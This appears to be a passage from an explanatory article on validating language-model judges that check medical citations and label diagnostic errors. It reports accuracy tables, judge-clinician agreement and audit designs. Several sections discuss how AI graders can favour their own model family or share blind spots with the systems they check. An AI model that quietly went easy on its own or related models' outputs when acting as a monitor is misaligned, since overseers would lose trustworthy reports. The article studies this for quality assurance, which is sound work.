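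SourceCheckup produces three scores: the share of links that work, the share of statements with support, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. The preprint gives these results for models from January 2024:

| Model | Working links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
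| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search fixed the problem with links, but many answers still lacked full support from their sources. GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. If those all counted as failures, they made up more than 40% of the answers without full support. Nearly 80% of the system's answers had full support on questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% did on questions from Reddit, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources. Diagnosing a patient is probably more like answering the Reddit questions.

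The journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. At two minutes per pair, one person would need about 48 working weeks to grade them all. Between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support. These models are all out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any model.

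### Comparing the judge with doctors

In the preprint, three US-licensed doctors assessed 284 pairs. Any two doctors agreed with each other on 85.2% of them on average. The judge agreed with the individual doctors on 81%, 85% and 88%, an average of about 85%, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a very good result for a model from 2023. The judge agreed with the doctors' majority verdict more often, on 88.0% of pairs, but a majority verdict is easier to agree with because it smooths out individual mistakes.

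The true agreement may be somewhat lower. According to the methods section, the doctors scored whether the judge's decision was correct, which suggests they saw the decision before making their own. Wu and colleagues also report no significant difference between the judge's verdicts and the doctors' (p = 0.21), but their test compares only averages. If the judge and the doctors each rejected 30% of the pairs, the test would show no significant difference even if they had rejected completely different pairs.

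In a further check, doctors read 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the judge had marked as unsupported. They agreed with the judge on 105, so about one flag in twenty was a false alarm. The check can't show how many unsupported statements the judge missed, because it included no statements that the judge had accepted.

GPT-4 graded its own answers in the main comparison, so the researchers also tested 100 pairs from Claude 2.1. Agreement was 89%, which gives no sign that GPT-4 favoured its own answers, although a sample of 100 could easily miss a modest bias.

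### Judges that assign failure modes

Judging why an answer is wrong is harder than checking whether a source contains a claim, and the evidence that language models can do it is weaker. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 models with public weights on 326,100 medical exam questions, nearly all in Chinese. Three language models, in some cases ones that had themselves been tested, then sorted the wrong answers into four categories. The researchers recorded a category only if at least two of the three chose it. Knowledge gaps accounted for 38.2% of errors, reasoning failures for 29.4%, hallucinations for 21.7% and misread instructions for 10.7%.

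Two of the researchers, both with clinical backgrounds, reviewed 100 of the errors, and the judges' labels matched theirs in 87%. Labels chosen at random in the published proportions would have matched about 29% of the time, so kappa would be roughly 0.8, which is high by the usual standards.

Bi and colleagues nevertheless call the shares exploratory, which seems right. One of the judges, Qwen3-235B, was also among the models they tested, and it answered only 55% of the Chinese questions correctly. Given the official answer, such a judge could identify that another model was wrong, but not necessarily why. The four shares also add up to 100%, so the researchers must have left out any errors that the three judges each put in a different category, which were probably the hardest to classify.

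An audit using Spanish exams had much less consistent results. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. Claude Opus sorted 253 wrong answers into eight categories, and Claude Sonnet independently labelled 231 of them. Kappa for agreement on the category was 0.43. If Sonnet used each category about as often as Opus did, the two chose the same category for only about 58% of the errors.

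Their ratings of potential harm also differed (kappa 0.38). Opus marked 6.3% of its errors as potentially harmful to a patient if someone followed the answer, and Sonnet marked 11.7%. A hospital that used these ratings to decide which errors to fix first would have a list almost twice as long with Sonnet as with Opus.

A smaller test with three judges gave a kappa of 0.76, but it covered only 59 errors from the medical and nursing exams. No clinician checked any of the labels, and most of the errors came from Claude models, so the judges were largely grading errors from their own model family. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about safety.

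Even if the judges had agreed perfectly, they could all have been wrong. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, because both may make the same kinds of error. Choosing judges from different developers reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it. A two-out-of-three vote can reduce random errors, but the team still needs clinicians to find the shared ones.

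### A simple rule that caught a missed error

Some checks don't need a language model. Yin gave a model 20 fictional patients, ten textbook cases and ten harder ones. On the harder ones, the model sometimes made a confident diagnosis without enough evidence, once with a stated confidence of 0.7 and no laboratory results. Yin then wrote a simple rule that checks whether the case contains the laboratory results a diagnosis needs. After some adjustment, the rule flagged all three overconfident diagnoses and no others. A human reviewer had marked one of the three as correct.

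A reviewer who recognizes the disease may not notice that the evidence for it is missing, because the diagnosis can still be plausible or even right. A program that checks for a particular result will reliably detect when that result is missing.

Yin later replaced the rule with the Alvarado score, an established points system for suspected appendicitis. If some of the eight inputs are missing, the program calculates the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. One patient's range was 3 to 8, which is too wide to support a diagnosis. Another's was 7 to 9, which indicates a high risk whatever the missing result is.

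This is a good demonstration of an idea but weak evidence of how well it works. There were only three errors to find, Yin adjusted the rule before reporting that it raised no false alarms, and Yin also decided that the human reviewer had been wrong. The same kind of rule could still have flagged the missing orotic acid result for the newborn whom DeepRare diagnosed with OTC deficiency.

### Why agreement with doctors is not enough

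A language model that checks references can agree with doctors most of the time and still be useless for finding faults, because most references are sound. The physicians who reviewed DeepRare's references accepted 95.4% of them on average. A program that accepted every reference would have agreed with them about 95% of the time.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are faulty and a judge is right about 88% of the 1,000. Its 120 mistakes could all be false alarms, which would mean it found every fault, or they could be 100 missed faults and 20 false alarms, which would mean it found none.

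The team therefore has to measure the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty references it flags) separately from its specificity (the share of sound references it accepts). The table shows two judges that each flag 12% of 1,000 references. The true fault rate comes from the same correction used for clinicians' missed faults, with sensitivity as the detection rate and 100% minus specificity as the false rejection rate.

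| | More accurate judge | Less accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.8% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98.6% | 90% |
| True fault rate | (12 − 1.4) ÷ (96.8 − 1.4) ≈ 11% | (12 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10) ≈ 3% |
| Real faults among the 120 flagged | 108 | 23 |
| Faults missed | 4 | 6 |
| Correct verdicts | 98% | 90% |

The less accurate judge assesses 90% of the references correctly, but four out of five of its flags are wrong. A team that published its 12% flag rate as the system's fault rate would be reporting about four times the true rate.

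The higher rates come from Shin and colleagues' automated verifier, which checks references against PubMed. They may not hold for a model that judges whether a reference supports a claim, which is a harder task, or even for another model that checks references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) asked twelve language models without database access to identify faulty references in a set that mostly cited computer science papers. The models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the sound references.

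A model with database access can still misjudge references. With access, GPT-5.1 found 97% of the faulty references, up from 84%, but it also wrongly flagged 48% of the sound ones, up from 41%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by running a rule-based program first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this combination found 99% of the faults and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the sound references. They regard this performance as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the test.

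### Dividing the work between judges and clinicians

The procedure for checking identifiers also works for checking whether sources support the claims that cite them, except that clinicians must do the human review. Ordinary software first checks the identifiers and looks for missing test results. The language model judge then compares every claim with its cited source. Clinicians read every reference the judge flags and a random sample of those it accepts. They also read any reference for which the judge's result is inconclusive or its quotation isn't in the source.

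Suppose that an audit covers 10,000 references and the judge flags 1,200. Clinicians read all 1,200 and find that 900 are faulty. They also read a random 400 of the other 8,800 and find 8 faulty ones, or 2%, which suggests that the judge missed about 176 faults in all. The calculation is:

Fault rate = (900 + 2% × 8,800) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10.8%

Sensitivity = 900 ÷ (900 + 176) ≈ 84%

The clinicians read 1,600 references instead of 10,000, which takes 53 hours instead of 333 at two minutes each. A busy team will be tempted to skip the random sample, but without it nobody would know about the missed faults. Most of the uncertainty in the overall fault rate comes from this sample. With 8 faults in 400, the true rate among the accepted references could be from about 1% to 4%, so the overall fault rate is between about 10% and 12.5%. These intervals assume that the team draws the sample from many different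 cases.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a similar design to test a citation checker. The researchers sampled 75 citations that the checker had confirmed, 75 it had classed as probable matches and 75 it had classed as hallucinated. Eight of the "hallucinated" citations turned out to be real. The second opinion came from GPT-4.1-mini with web search, but in an audit it should come from a person, because the purpose is to find errors that models share.

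Clinicians shouldn't know which references the judge flagged. The team can mix flagged and accepted references and hide the judge's grades until the clinicians have recorded their own. The clinicians will still miss some faults, so the team should plant known faults in the references they review, as in any other audit.

Clinicians need to spend more time on failure modes. When agreement is as low as in the Spanish audit, the judge's labels are only suggestions. Without seeing those labels, clinicians should label every case that either the judge or the codebook's harm scale puts in the highest category, and a random sample of the rest. If the clinicians' labels agree well with the judge's on the sample, the team can use the judge's labels for the remaining cases and publish the level of agreement beside them. If not, the team can still use the judge to find the relevant passages.

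Clinicians also have to look for what is missing. A judge that checks claims one at a time could accept everything DeepRare wrote about OTC deficiency without noticing that the list omits CPS1 deficiency. Yin points out that verification in general has this limit, because checking the proposed answers can't show that no others were overlooked. A disease profile like those in VeriDx would let a judge check for some omissions, but a specialist has to write or approve it.

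A source can also support a claim and still be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. SourceCheckup doesn't address the second question, so clinicians still have to decide, for example, whether a study of adults is good enough evidence for treating a newborn.

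### Repeating the validation

A judge's sensitivity and specificity apply only to the instructions and diagnostic system it was tested with. The team should record the exact version of the judge, the instructions and the diagnostic system, and measure both rates again when any of them changes.

Providers can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Kim and colleagues describe their scores for hosted models as dated snapshots and warn that comparing scores from different dates can change the conclusions. A review team can detect such changes by keeping a few hundred references with settled verdicts and running the model it uses as a judge on them every month. If the judge starts to miss faults it used to find, the team should stop using its grades until clinicians have tested it again.

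That fixed set won't reveal a problem when the diagnostic system changes, because it contains only the old system's faults. For example, if the old system's usual fault was inventing titles, the set can't show whether the judge would detect a real title paired with another paper's PubMed number. After each update, clinicians need to grade a new sample of the system's output, including references that the judge accepted.
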